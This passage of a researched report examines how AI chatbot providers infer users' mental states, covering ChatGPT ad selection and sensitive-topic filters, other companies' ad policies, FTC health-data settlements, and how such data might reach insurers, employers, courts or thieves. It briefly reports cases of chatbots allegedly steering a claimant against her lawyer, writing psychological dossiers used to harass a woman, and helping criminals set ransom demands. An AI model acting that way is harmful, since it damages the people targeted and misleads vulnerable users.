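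Correct labels can also be unwelcome. Participants rated 15 of the 215 conclusions as accurate but uncomfortable. One was about legal records connected with a participant's gender identity, and the participant said it felt like "a little bit of a violation" in the current political climate. Participants rated another 22 as both uncomfortable and inaccurate. In one case, a person had pasted a job advertisement into a chat, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. In the survey by Ford and colleagues, respondents tended to agree that this kind of analysis could end up "outing" people as depressed.

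People who fear such labels may start to disguise what they write. Ten of the 21 people interviewed by Kwesi and colleagues already left out or altered personal details. One woman in her late sixties or early seventies asked the chatbot to tell her story as if she were a 65-year-old character in a book. That protects her a little, but if she became suicidal, a classifier might label her messages as fiction and fail to flag them.

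## Use of inferred mental states in advertising

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. By October it was selling them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used its ad platform, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear below replies to adults on the free plan and the Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the US. Selling ads gives OpenAI a commercial reason to infer what users want, which often depends on how they feel. The company also promises to keep ads away from people in distress, which requires its software to recognize when someone is distressed.

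### How ChatGPT picks an ad

Suppose a man on the free plan asks ChatGPT to help him choose a mattress because he wakes at three every night.

To advertise in ChatGPT, a mattress company supplies an ad and a "context hint", as it can't buy the keyword "mattress". *CHO-Bench* (2026), a study of how these hints affect ad rankings, describes them as plain-language text about what the ad offers, who may find it useful and when. The company might write "for people who sleep badly or wake with back pain".

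EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI then selects an ad. Its software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find ads that might match. A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), this model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation. The software checks each candidate ad for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, and an auction then sets the placement and price. A final filter can block an ad that seems inappropriate. All of this runs separately from the model that writes the reply, and OpenAI says that ads don't influence its answers.

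OpenAI's advertiser guide to *Ads in ChatGPT* calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It doesn't give a formula, but in a common version the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If the mattress company bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.9, its score of 2.7 beats the 2.5 of a hotel chain that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.5. The mattress company then pays just enough to stay ahead, about $2.78. A better guess about what the man needs can therefore matter as much as a higher bid. OpenAI has also had a direct interest in predicting who will click since May 2026, when its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced payment per click.

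The man's mental state could affect the choice of ad in several ways. He may describe it in the chat, or ChatGPT may remember it from an earlier one. An advertiser could target it with a hint such as "for people who feel burned out", if OpenAI accepted the wording. The software could also learn from clicks that people who write weary messages at night respond to certain ads, and rank those ads higher even if no one had created a label for weariness. OpenAI doesn't list mood among the signals it uses, but it does list the "context and intent" of the conversation, and a model that reads several turns to judge intent will probably also pick up some of the mood.

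### Whether past conversations count

Published accounts differ on whether ChatGPT uses old chats to choose ads. OpenAI wrote in February, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Pogorelec (2026) later reported, in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, that the choice depends on the current topic, rough location and device type until the user opts in to the use of more data.

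According to OpenAI's current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company can use past chats and memories when ad personalization is on. When it is off, OpenAI can use only the current chat and basic details such as general location. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Pogorelec's article appeared on August 31, the day OpenAI opened its ad-buying tool to advertisers across Europe, so the article may describe the European arrangement, although it doesn't name a region.

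Users can turn off personalization or block only the use of past chats and memory. They can also see which topics OpenAI has used and delete their ads data. Temporary chats contain no ads.

OpenAI bars ads beside sensitive conversations, but doesn't say in its help page or ad policies whether a sensitive conversation can affect which ads appear later beside ordinary ones. Suppose ChatGPT has saved a memory that the woman with the secret mission barely sleeps. If she asks for a curry recipe the following week, an ad for a sleep supplement beside the recipe might comply with the placement rules. OpenAI may filter out such memories when it selects ads, but it hasn't promised to.

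Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, not chats or memories. But if the mattress company runs one ad with a hint about insomnia and another with a hint about back pain, and links them to different pages, it can guess why each visitor came. If the visitor buys something, the company also learns their name.

Users may also tell advertisers about their mental states directly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business sponsors and users can talk to after clicking an ad. OpenAI tells users that advertisers see any messages sent to them directly. But a user who has just been discussing sleepless nights with ChatGPT may not notice that they are now talking to a mattress seller's agent and that the seller will see what they write to it.

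### How OpenAI's rules have changed

| 2026 | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| February | No ads "near sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" |
| April | Conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice no longer blocked automatically; sensitive conversations still excluded |
| July | A list of health and finance products that approved US advertisers may promote |
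| August | Ads for licensed legal services permitted in the US |
| November | A more detailed list of the conversations that ads must avoid |

The April change matters most for mental health. In February, OpenAI barred ads from conversations about insomnia treatments because the topic was medical. Now it bars them only if it decides the conversation is also sensitive.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, exclude conversations that involve a sensitive health condition, significant mental health distress in a specific person, or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. They also exclude conversations that involve emotional vulnerability or serious instability, such as grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. But a passing reference to such a subject doesn't necessarily exclude a conversation.

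OpenAI lets approved US health advertisers promote dietary supplements, health apps, medical tests and minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, among other things. It forbids health ads that exploit distress or body image. Approved financial advertisers may offer credit cards and personal loans, but not debt settlement.

SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in ChatGPT in the United States in July 2026 and got ads on 25.94% of them, and on 28.69% of those in its healthcare category. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* explains that this doesn't show OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were commercial queries and SE Ranking didn't publish them. Someone comparing prices for blood tests may not be disclosing anything about themselves. About one in seven ads was no more closely related to its own prompt than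 to a random one, so the matching was fairly crude.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an academic audit by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa. They created 91 accounts for simulated people of different incomes and racial groups, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. Each additional $1,000 in the median household income associated with an account reduced the odds of seeing an ad by 2%, so a $50,000 difference would reduce them by almost two-thirds. The researchers couldn't explain the pattern, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer users.

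Researchers could use the same method to test whether old conversations affect which ads people see, where the rules have a gap. They could give some accounts a history of chats about insomnia or loneliness, have every account ask for the same recipes, and compare the ads.

### Detecting distress in order to avoid it

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) asked how ChatGPT could tell which of the billions of personal questions it receives are sensitive. Any answer involves inferring users' mental states. The categories OpenAI excludes from advertising go beyond the three in its published estimates of distress to include loneliness, grief and relationship trouble. A rule meant to protect vulnerable people from advertisers therefore requires OpenAI to look for more kinds of vulnerability than its suicide prevention work does. OpenAI doesn't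 say whether it uses the same classifiers for both purposes.

Zaman and Hoque ran a classifier over 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found personal health information in 21.31%. Much of it was background, such as a user's age or job in a question about fitness. About 16% of those conversations, or 3.4% of the total, described active symptoms such as pain or a rash. If OpenAI excluded every chat with a personal health detail, it might lose a fifth of its opportunities to show an ad. Its exception for passing references avoids that loss, but relies on software to assess how much a detail matters.

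A false alarm does the user no harm here, because she just sees no ad. OpenAI could therefore have the filter act on much weaker evidence than one that triggers alerts to relatives, but it would lose ad revenue. That revenue reached an annual pace of $1 billion in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). If a filter wrongly removed ads from 1% of users, and those users brought in an average amount, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a year. At 10%, it would lose $100 million. Because missed cases harm the user rather than OpenAI, the company has a financial interest in removing ads less often than she might choose.

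An ad filter could miss the woman with the secret mission. On the fifth night, she asks for the next flight to Washington and a credit card with a high limit. Neither request mentions her health, so a filter that checks only this chat would classify her as a traveler. People in a manic episode may spend recklessly, and credit cards are among the products that OpenAI may allow in ads. To detect the risk, the filter would need a record of her previous four nights of chats, and she might object to that even more than to the ad.

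Distress is harder to detect in simple questions. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gave the example of someone who asks how to wind down after a stressful day and sees an ad for alcohol delivery. OpenAI has since published a ban on alcohol and gambling ads. Banning ads for a product protects everyone, including people whose distress the software misses, so it is more reliable than a filter that has to judge each user.

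Ads for products that seem safe can also be risky. The same question could bring up an ad for a supplement or a meditation app. For most people that would be harmless, but a man who drinks every night to get to sleep might try the supplement instead of seeing a doctor. Even an excellent classifier couldn't identify him from that message, because he typed the same words as everyone else.

OpenAI's ad filter could check a conversation, withhold the ad and delete the result immediately, but OpenAI hasn't said how long it keeps these results.

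### Meta and other companies

Meta uses conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose ads on its social networks. It announced the change in October 2025 and began on December 16. The policy covers text and voice conversations, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), and excludes users in the UK, the EU and South Korea. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about sensitive topics, including health, sexual orientation and political views, for advertising. Users can adjust their ad preferences, but Meta offered no setting that keeps their AI chats out of ad targeting altogether.

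Meta's software, like OpenAI's, therefore has to recognize that a conversation concerns health before it can exclude it from ad targeting. "I've been depressed since the divorce" is easy to recognize. A request for things to do alone at weekends could come from a contented hiker or from someone who is desperately lonely, and would probably count as an interest in hobbies. The resulting ad may appear days later on Instagram, where the user is unlikely to connect it with the chat. In 2017 Meta denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state, but it did not yet have an assistant to which people described their emotions.

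Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. It extended ads in AI Overviews to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). But in January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

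Microsoft has run search ads in its Copilot chatbot since it was called Bing Chat. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) described Microsoft's plan for a feature that would base ads on the whole session, not just the latest prompt. That should make ads more relevant, but a whole session also reveals more about a person's mood.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, began running ads in August 2025, according to Gross and van Kolfschooten, in *Advertising to the distressed*. They note that xAI reserves the right to use personal information "to identify new customers".

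Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026 and promised to keep Claude free of ads. Its announcement, *Claude is a space to think*, used the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. Anthropic argued that an assistant without ads can explore the causes, while one that depends on ads also has a reason to look for a sale. Anthropic also had a competitive motive, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* noted that the company advertised the difference at the Super Bowl. Such positions can change. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recalled that Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024.

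### BetterHelp, GoodRx and Cerebral

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has settled with three online health companies that it accused of passing sensitive information to advertising platforms.

| Company | What it shared, according to the FTC | Recipients | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines | Users' prescriptions and health conditions | Facebook, Google, Criteo and others | $1.5 million penalty (2023) |
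| BetterHelp, an online counseling service | Email addresses, IP addresses and answers to a health questionnaire | Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest | $7.8 million for customers (2023) |
| Cerebral, an online mental health clinic | Details of nearly 3.2 million people, including medical and prescription histories | LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others | More than $7 million in refunds and penalties (2024) |

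The FTC alleged that GoodRx made lists of people who had bought particular medicines, such as blood pressure drugs, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them health-related ads. BetterHelp told Facebook which people had previously been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them ads for counseling. Cerebral's penalty was originally $10 million, but the FTC suspended all but $2 million because the company couldn't pay. The settlements barred GoodRx and BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising, and Cerebral from using it for most advertising.

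An email address on a list of counseling clients suggests, without any classifier, that its owner has sought help, even if the list contains no diagnosis. A list of users whose chats had triggered a distress filter, or who had clicked an ad with a hint about panic attacks, would also suggest something about their mental states.

OpenAI's promise to keep conversations from advertisers covers the kind of sharing that the FTC alleged in these cases, but not OpenAI's use of the information for its own ad business. BetterHelp had to send data to Facebook because Facebook had the advertising system. OpenAI has both the conversations and the advertising system, so it can match people with ads without sending their chats to another company.

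The FTC cases also relied heavily on the companies' broken promises to keep customers' information private. A chatbot provider that openly described its ad targeting would be harder to accuse of deception, even if the practice made its users uncomfortable.

### Does psychological targeting work?

In the best-known study, *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook likes to estimate whether people were extraverted or open to new experiences, then ran real ad campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people. Ads that matched a person's estimated personality attracted up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones.

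The percentages are large, but purchases were rare. In the campaign for a beauty retailer, the ads reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. If matched and mismatched ads had reached equal numbers of people, a 50% advantage would have meant roughly 80 extra purchases. That could be valuable to a retailer that pays little for its ads, but the matching would have changed the behavior of very few of the people reached.

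Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. The original researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to ads. Facebook's software delivered each ad to the people it predicted would respond, so the groups may have differed in ways other than personality. Some or all of the advantage could have come from Facebook's choice of audience.

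Language models make tailored ads cheaper to produce, but that doesn't prove tailoring works. In an experiment with 400 people, *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) tested ads written for people high in openness or neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions. Participants chose the AI's ads 51.1% of the time and those by human experts 48.9% of the time, which was no real difference. The experiment compared AI with human writers, so it can't show whether an ad aimed at anxious people sells more to them than an ordinary ad.

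An ad's format may matter as much as its targeting. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that profiled users from their chat history and worked product recommendations into its answers. Many of the 179 participants did not notice the ads. This result doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT's current format, because OpenAI labels its ads and keeps them below the reply. Lurie and her colleagues confirmed that the ads were clearly separate.

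None of these studies tested ads on people in the middle of a crisis. Personality is fairly stable, but a manic episode or a sleepless week can, within days, change what someone will buy. An advertiser might gain more by reaching such a person at the right time than by tailoring the ad to their personality. Testing this ethically would be hard, because researchers would have to try to sell things to people who were unwell. The modest results for personality targeting therefore provide little reassurance about ads that target people in distress.

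### The argument over paying for free access

Gross and van Kolfschooten argue that companies should not treat emotional confessions as commercial data. They say chatbots have become "quasi-therapeutic spaces", but providers don't have a therapist's duty of confidentiality. They fear a company could classify a lonely user as "receptive to emotional messaging" and show ads when the person is least able to resist. Someone who talks about insomnia might see expensive therapy apps, and someone unhappy with their body might see cosmetic procedures. Such ads could worsen the problem that brought the person to the chatbot.

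The paper's evidence that this already happens is thin. It quotes privacy policies, but some of the extracts cover only routine matters. The one for ChatGPT, for example, is about sharing data with suppliers such as hosting and payment companies. The paper doesn't identify a chatbot company that has sold ads based on a label like "receptive to emotional messaging". Its examples are realistic, however, because OpenAI lets approved advertisers promote both health apps and minor cosmetic procedures. Users' protection therefore depends on the placement filter and on OpenAI's ban on ads that prey on body image.

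OpenAI replies that ads help to pay for a service that more than a billion people use each week, many of them for free. This argument deserves some weight when people use the service for mental health support, because about half the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed couldn't afford or get professional care. A subscription fee could exclude the people Gross and van Kolfschooten want to protect. Free users who dislike ads can turn them off if they accept fewer messages and features. Most members of Forrester's consumer panel would accept ads in return for free access, although they didn't want companies to use or sell their personal data without permission.

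*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of a single dominant provider that sets the quality, price and number of ads for each plan. In this model, advertising can give more people a useful service but leave others worse off, including subscribers who see no ads. Plans that combine a fee with some ads may also be of lower quality than if the company relied on subscriptions alone. These results depend on the model's assumptions and don't show what has happened to ChatGPT.

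The free-access argument supports having ads much more strongly than it supports using inferred mental states to choose them, because ads for groceries and holidays can also pay for free chats. To show that it needs ad revenue from sensitive conversations, OpenAI would have to publish how much revenue it loses by excluding them. Its ads currently bring in about a dollar a year for each weekly user. Internal documents had projected losses of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, so the company will be under pressure to raise its ad revenue per user. It could do so by showing more ads, charging advertisers more, or treating fewer conversations as sensitive.

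## Insurance, employment, court cases and data breaches

A user can ignore an ad that exploits her distress more easily than she can escape the effects of an insurer refusing her cover, an employer dismissing her or a judge limiting her time with her children. Inferred mental-state data could reach some of these decision-makers more easily than others. Courts have made OpenAI hand over millions of chats, but no chatbot provider is known to have given an insurer any data.

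| Route | Documented | Possible, but no known case | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Insurers buy personal data from brokers, and one described a claimant's ChatGPT exchange in a lawsuit | A provider sells chats or distress labels to an insurer | Providers' privacy promises and state insurance rules |
| Employment | Employers can retrieve chats from work accounts, and some score the mood of staff messages | A provider tells an employer that it has flagged a worker | Disability law and separate personal accounts |
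| Courts | Judges order providers to keep, hand over and publish chats | A parent's distress scores become evidence in a custody case | A federal privacy law and judges' limits on broad requests |
| Breaches | A thief extorts therapy patients, and chats leak through links and browser extensions | A thief steals a provider's distress labels | Security and early deletion |

### Insurance

New America's *How Mental Health Apps Are Handling Personal Information* (2024) suggested that apps might share users' disclosures with health insurers, which could then raise premiums or deny coverage. It gave no example, and most US health plans can't legally refuse people or charge them more because of a mental illness.

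Life, disability and long-term care insurers have much more freedom. They can generally ask about an applicant's psychiatric history and use the answer to set a price or refuse cover. Many disability policies pay for only two years if the cause is a mental illness, but much longer if it is physical. An insurer could therefore use signs of depression to argue that a claimant with back pain is unable to work because of depression instead.

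Suppose the woman with the secret mission applies for disability insurance, and the form asks whether a doctor has ever treated her for a mental disorder. No clinician has ever examined her, so she can truthfully answer no. But a stored label such as "possible mania" would give the insurer a reason to doubt her answer.

In November 2016, the British car insurer Admiral planned to offer first-time drivers discounts based on their Facebook posts and likes. Its software would look for signs of a careful personality, such as short, concrete sentences. Facebook blocked the plan just before the launch because its policy barred companies from using its data to decide who was eligible for a product. This policy protected applicants, but Facebook could have changed it.

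New York's insurance regulator went further in a January 2019 circular to life insurers. It noted that some models were said to predict people's health from their shopping, social media and internet activity. Insurers could use outside data only if they could show that it had a sound actuarial basis and didn't discriminate unlawfully. They also had to give rejected applicants the specific reasons, even if a supplier kept its algorithm secret. These rules don't ban mental health data, but they make it risky for an insurer to secretly use a chatbot's label of an applicant's mental health.

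### Data brokers

An insurer could also get such data from a broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. *A Health Privacy 'Check-Up'* (Geoghegan and Winters, 2025) describes a 2023 Duke University study in which Joanne Kim approached brokers as a potential buyer of data on Americans' mental health. The ten most engaged brokers advertised data on people with depression, anxiety, insomnia and bipolar disorder, along with details such as their age, zip code and credit score.

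Geoghegan and Winters report that life and health insurers buy broker data to target ads, and that some health insurers have used it to predict costs. They cite a 2018 ProPublica investigation, which found that brokers might treat someone who bought plus-size clothes as at risk of depression. A label based on months of chats would look like strong evidence by comparison, even if the classifier was often wrong.

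Data brokers can get chats through a browser extension even if the chatbot's provider promises not to sell them. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with more than six million users, was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. According to the extension's privacy policy, its maker shared browsing data with an affiliated data broker. There is no evidence that any of these conversations reached an insurer.

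### Disputed claims

An insurer is more likely to see chats after a claim than before it sells a policy, because a lawsuit gives it a legal way to demand them.

In the closest known case, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in March 2026. The case involves Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. According to Houston Harbaugh's *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File*, Nippon alleges that after her lawyer replied to her doubts about the settlement, she gave ChatGPT the reply and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". ChatGPT allegedly told her the reply was emotionally manipulative, and she fired the lawyer and tried to reopen the case. Nippon therefore described a claimant's emotional exchange with a chatbot in a public filing, but it did so to blame OpenAI for Nippon's legal costs, not to set a premium or deny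 a benefit.

Defense lawyers are preparing to ask for chatbot conversations more often. The law firm Tyson & Mendes published a guide, *From Novelty to Evidence*, with a prompt that an injured person would have to enter into their own chatbot. The prompt is a request for a dated list of every conversation about the accident, including those that mention symptoms, diagnosis or treatment. A liability insurer usually pays for the defense in these cases, so its staff could learn what the injured person told the chatbot.

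Life insurers may have the strongest reason to look at users' chats. Many policies don't pay out for a suicide within the first two years, and an insurer may be able to cancel a recent policy if the applicant hid an illness. Medical records have a legal privilege that chats with a chatbot don't, and *The Use of Medical Records in Life Insurance Litigation* (Lenahan and Keshishian, 2025) discusses a court case about whether a patient can lose that privilege when an insurer revokes a policy.

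### Employment

An employer that supplies a chatbot may have records of employees' chats. On ChatGPT Enterprise, the employer's administrators control how long conversations are kept, and OpenAI offers a tool for exporting them to compliance software. Microsoft lets authorized investigators search employees' Copilot prompts. If a worker asks about her drinking through her office account, the question may end up in her employer's records. Whether anyone reads it depends on the employer's settings and policies.

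There is no evidence that AI providers share their distress flags with employers. But an employer that has the chat transcripts could run its own classifier on them, and some employers already analyze other messages this way. CNBC reported in February 2024 that companies including Walmart, Delta and Starbucks used software from a firm called Aware to monitor staff messages, and that its analytics tool measured sentiment and toxicity. Aware said the analytics tool couldn't name individual employees, but a separate tool for investigations could. There is no known case of an employer punishing someone over a distress score derived from chatbot conversations.

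US disability law limits the medical questions employers can ask and generally protects workers from dismissal over a real or perceived mental illness. But a worker can't easily challenge a mental health score she doesn't know about. The European Union bans most uses of AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, but the ban doesn't cover inferences from the meaning of what they type. Keeping personal conversations off a work account protects workers more reliably than either law, at least if they understand how it differs from a personal account.

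Someone else can also create the inference and send it to a person's workplace. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that her ex-boyfriend had ChatGPT write dozens of reports on her psychology, with scores, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Her lawyer, Moghaddas (2026), describes the reports in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order*. No privacy setting on Doe's own account could have prevented this. She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more.

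### Millions of chats in a copyright case

In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts but not Enterprise or Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). People who had confided in ChatGPT from personal accounts therefore could not have those chats erased.

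MLex reported in *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) that OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but that it still had to preserve older data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's servers may still hold a copy of a conversation about suicide that an American deleted in June 2025. OpenAI wrote that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data.

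The newspaper also wanted to read chats, and first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The court settled on a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld that order on January 5, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March, the first judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, also de-identified, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

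The second judge reasoned that users had voluntarily given their chats to a company, and that de-identification, a limited sample and strict rules on who could see the chats protected users well enough. That is reasonable if the lawyers only search for copied news articles, but the sample also contains whatever else people wrote. If suicidal thoughts appear in conversations at the rate OpenAI estimated for messages, 0.05%, about 10,000 of the 20 million chats would contain them. Someone who knows the writer can sometimes recognize her even after names are removed.

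Lawsuits also make it riskier to delete data. Erasing sensitive chats promptly protects users, but during a lawsuit a company's opponents may accuse it of destroying evidence. In July 2026, the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

### Chats as evidence about one person

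In a private lawsuit, the other side can't easily get a user's chats from the provider. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally stops communication services from disclosing the contents of users' messages, and it has no exception for civil subpoenas. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) concludes that the law probably covers chatbots, though no reported decision had squarely settled the question. Police can get messages with a warrant, and Stanford CIS (2026) argues that the same law requires a warrant for prompts and replies.

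The protection seems weaker when the provider is itself a defendant. In April 2026, a California judge gave OpenAI four days to give Doe's lawyers her ex-boyfriend's chat logs (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). That December, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to release ChatGPT conversations involving the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI had unsuccessfully invoked the Stored Communications Act (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). The judge allowed it to withhold only guidance on weapons and tactics and some identifying information.

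Both cases involved strong reasons for disclosure. Doe had learned of a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and wanted to know whether her ex-boyfriend was planning to hurt her. But a criminal court had found him mentally incompetent, and the logs probably record his delusions in detail.

A court can also order a party to a case to hand over their own chats, because users can download them. If a mother tells a chatbot at three in the morning that she can't cope with her baby, the father's lawyer could request that conversation in a custody dispute and present her exhausted remark as evidence that she is unfit. No published custody decision appears to have depended on such a chat. Tech Policy Press' *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* warns abuse survivors that what they tell a chatbot may surface in legal proceedings. Judges limit these requests,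 and Tyson & Mendes advises lawyers to ask for particular topics and dates because requests for someone's entire history will draw strong objections.

If the mother had said the same thing to a psychotherapist, she could often have kept it out of court. The US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for therapy in federal cases in 1996, and states have their own versions. Patients can lose it, for example by suing over emotional harm. Chatbot users have no equivalent privilege. *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying that users should have the "same concept of privacy" with AI as with a therapist.

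Some courts have protected chatbot records that users created while preparing a lawsuit, but none of the rulings described here would protect a remark about wanting to die. In June 2026, a New York judge blocked a subpoena for a person's ChatGPT records because they were legal research for a lawsuit (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026). A federal judge in Michigan reached a similar result for a woman representing herself. In a criminal case, however, a New York federal court refused to protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, and 31 AI documents became evidence (Bolivar, *US court rules AI chat logs not protected by attorney-client privilege*).

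AI companies can also defend themselves in court with what users confided to their chatbots. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company cited the teenager's statements to ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). That history is relevant to what caused his death.

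### Whether a court can demand the labels

Plaintiffs have begun to ask for internal labels as well as transcripts. Doe's ex-boyfriend had copied her on emails that showed OpenAI had banned him over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, then restored his account. In the *Complaint* (2026), her lawyers allege that OpenAI had never publicly disclosed a classifier with that name. They asked the court for the company's internal messages about the flag and the decision to reverse the ban. Bloomberg Law's report of the April order mentions the chat logs but not those messages.

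Courts can order a company to produce internal records. In the copyright case, a judge made OpenAI hand over Slack messages and emails about its training data (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025). The same principle seems to apply to a distress score that is relevant to a lawsuit.

Labels might be easier to obtain than chats. The Stored Communications Act most strictly limits disclosure of a message's contents, and lets providers give other customer records to private parties. A provider's opponent could argue that a label is one of those records. But the Act defines contents to include information about a message's meaning, which arguably covers a label such as "possible suicidal intent". No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot classifier's labels count as contents.

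The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* relies on such scores and on a stored memory that Adam had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The family's lawyers may not have needed OpenAI's files to get the scores, because OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers and anyone with a transcript can generate similar ones. Keeping labels secret therefore protects a user much less once someone else has the conversation.

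The value of a classifier's score as evidence depends on the dispute. In a lawsuit against a provider, a high score is evidence that the company had a warning, even if the warning was mistaken. In a custody case, a lawyer would use the same score to show that a parent is ill, and the classifier's error rate would matter much more. A judge could order a provider to disclose the score and still refuse to admit it at trial.

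These demands are likely to grow. California courts had grouped 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI by February 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Grieving families have good reason to ask what the company detected. But if every stored flag can become evidence of negligence, a company may detect less or keep less of what it finds.

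Police could also ask for every user in a category. "Reverse searches" start from a search term or a place instead of a suspect. The law professor Paul Ohm, whom Stanford CIS cites, expects investigators to extend them to chatbots, and argues that such searches are probably unlawful. If a provider had labeled its accounts, a simple database query could find every user in one town flagged for violent thoughts, and most of them might be novelists or people flagged by mistake.

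### Breaches and leaks

The theft of records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, shows what can happen when such material leaks. A hacker copied the records of about 33,000 patients, including therapists' notes. In 2020, about two years after the theft, he demanded 40 bitcoins, then worth about €450,000, from the company. When Vastaamo didn't pay, he published some of the records and emailed patients directly, asking each for €200 in bitcoin, or €500 if they waited more than a day. The whole database appeared online anyway, so paying couldn't have protected them. In 2024, a Finnish court sentenced the hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, to more than six years in prison.

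No comparable theft of conversations from a major chatbot provider has become public. The known leaks have mostly come from features and add-ons. The Washington Post analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had exposed through the "share" feature, according to the National Law Review. The conversations contained email addresses, phone numbers and intimate details that could identify people even without their names. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations that users had shared through links.

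Each additional copy of a chat is another place it could be stolen from. In September 2026, two users sued OpenAI, alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The suit alleges deliberate sharing, not a leak, but if the allegation is true, those companies' security matters as much as OpenAI's.

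Labels would make a breach worse by helping a thief choose victims. A list of accounts flagged for suicidal thoughts would be far easier to exploit than 20 million unsorted chats. But deleting the labels offers less protection than it once did, because a thief can use a language model to sort the chats. Psychiatric Times describes criminals who attacked 17 organizations in 2025, using Claude to analyze stolen financial data and decide how much ransom to demand.

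## How the law treats inferred mental-state data

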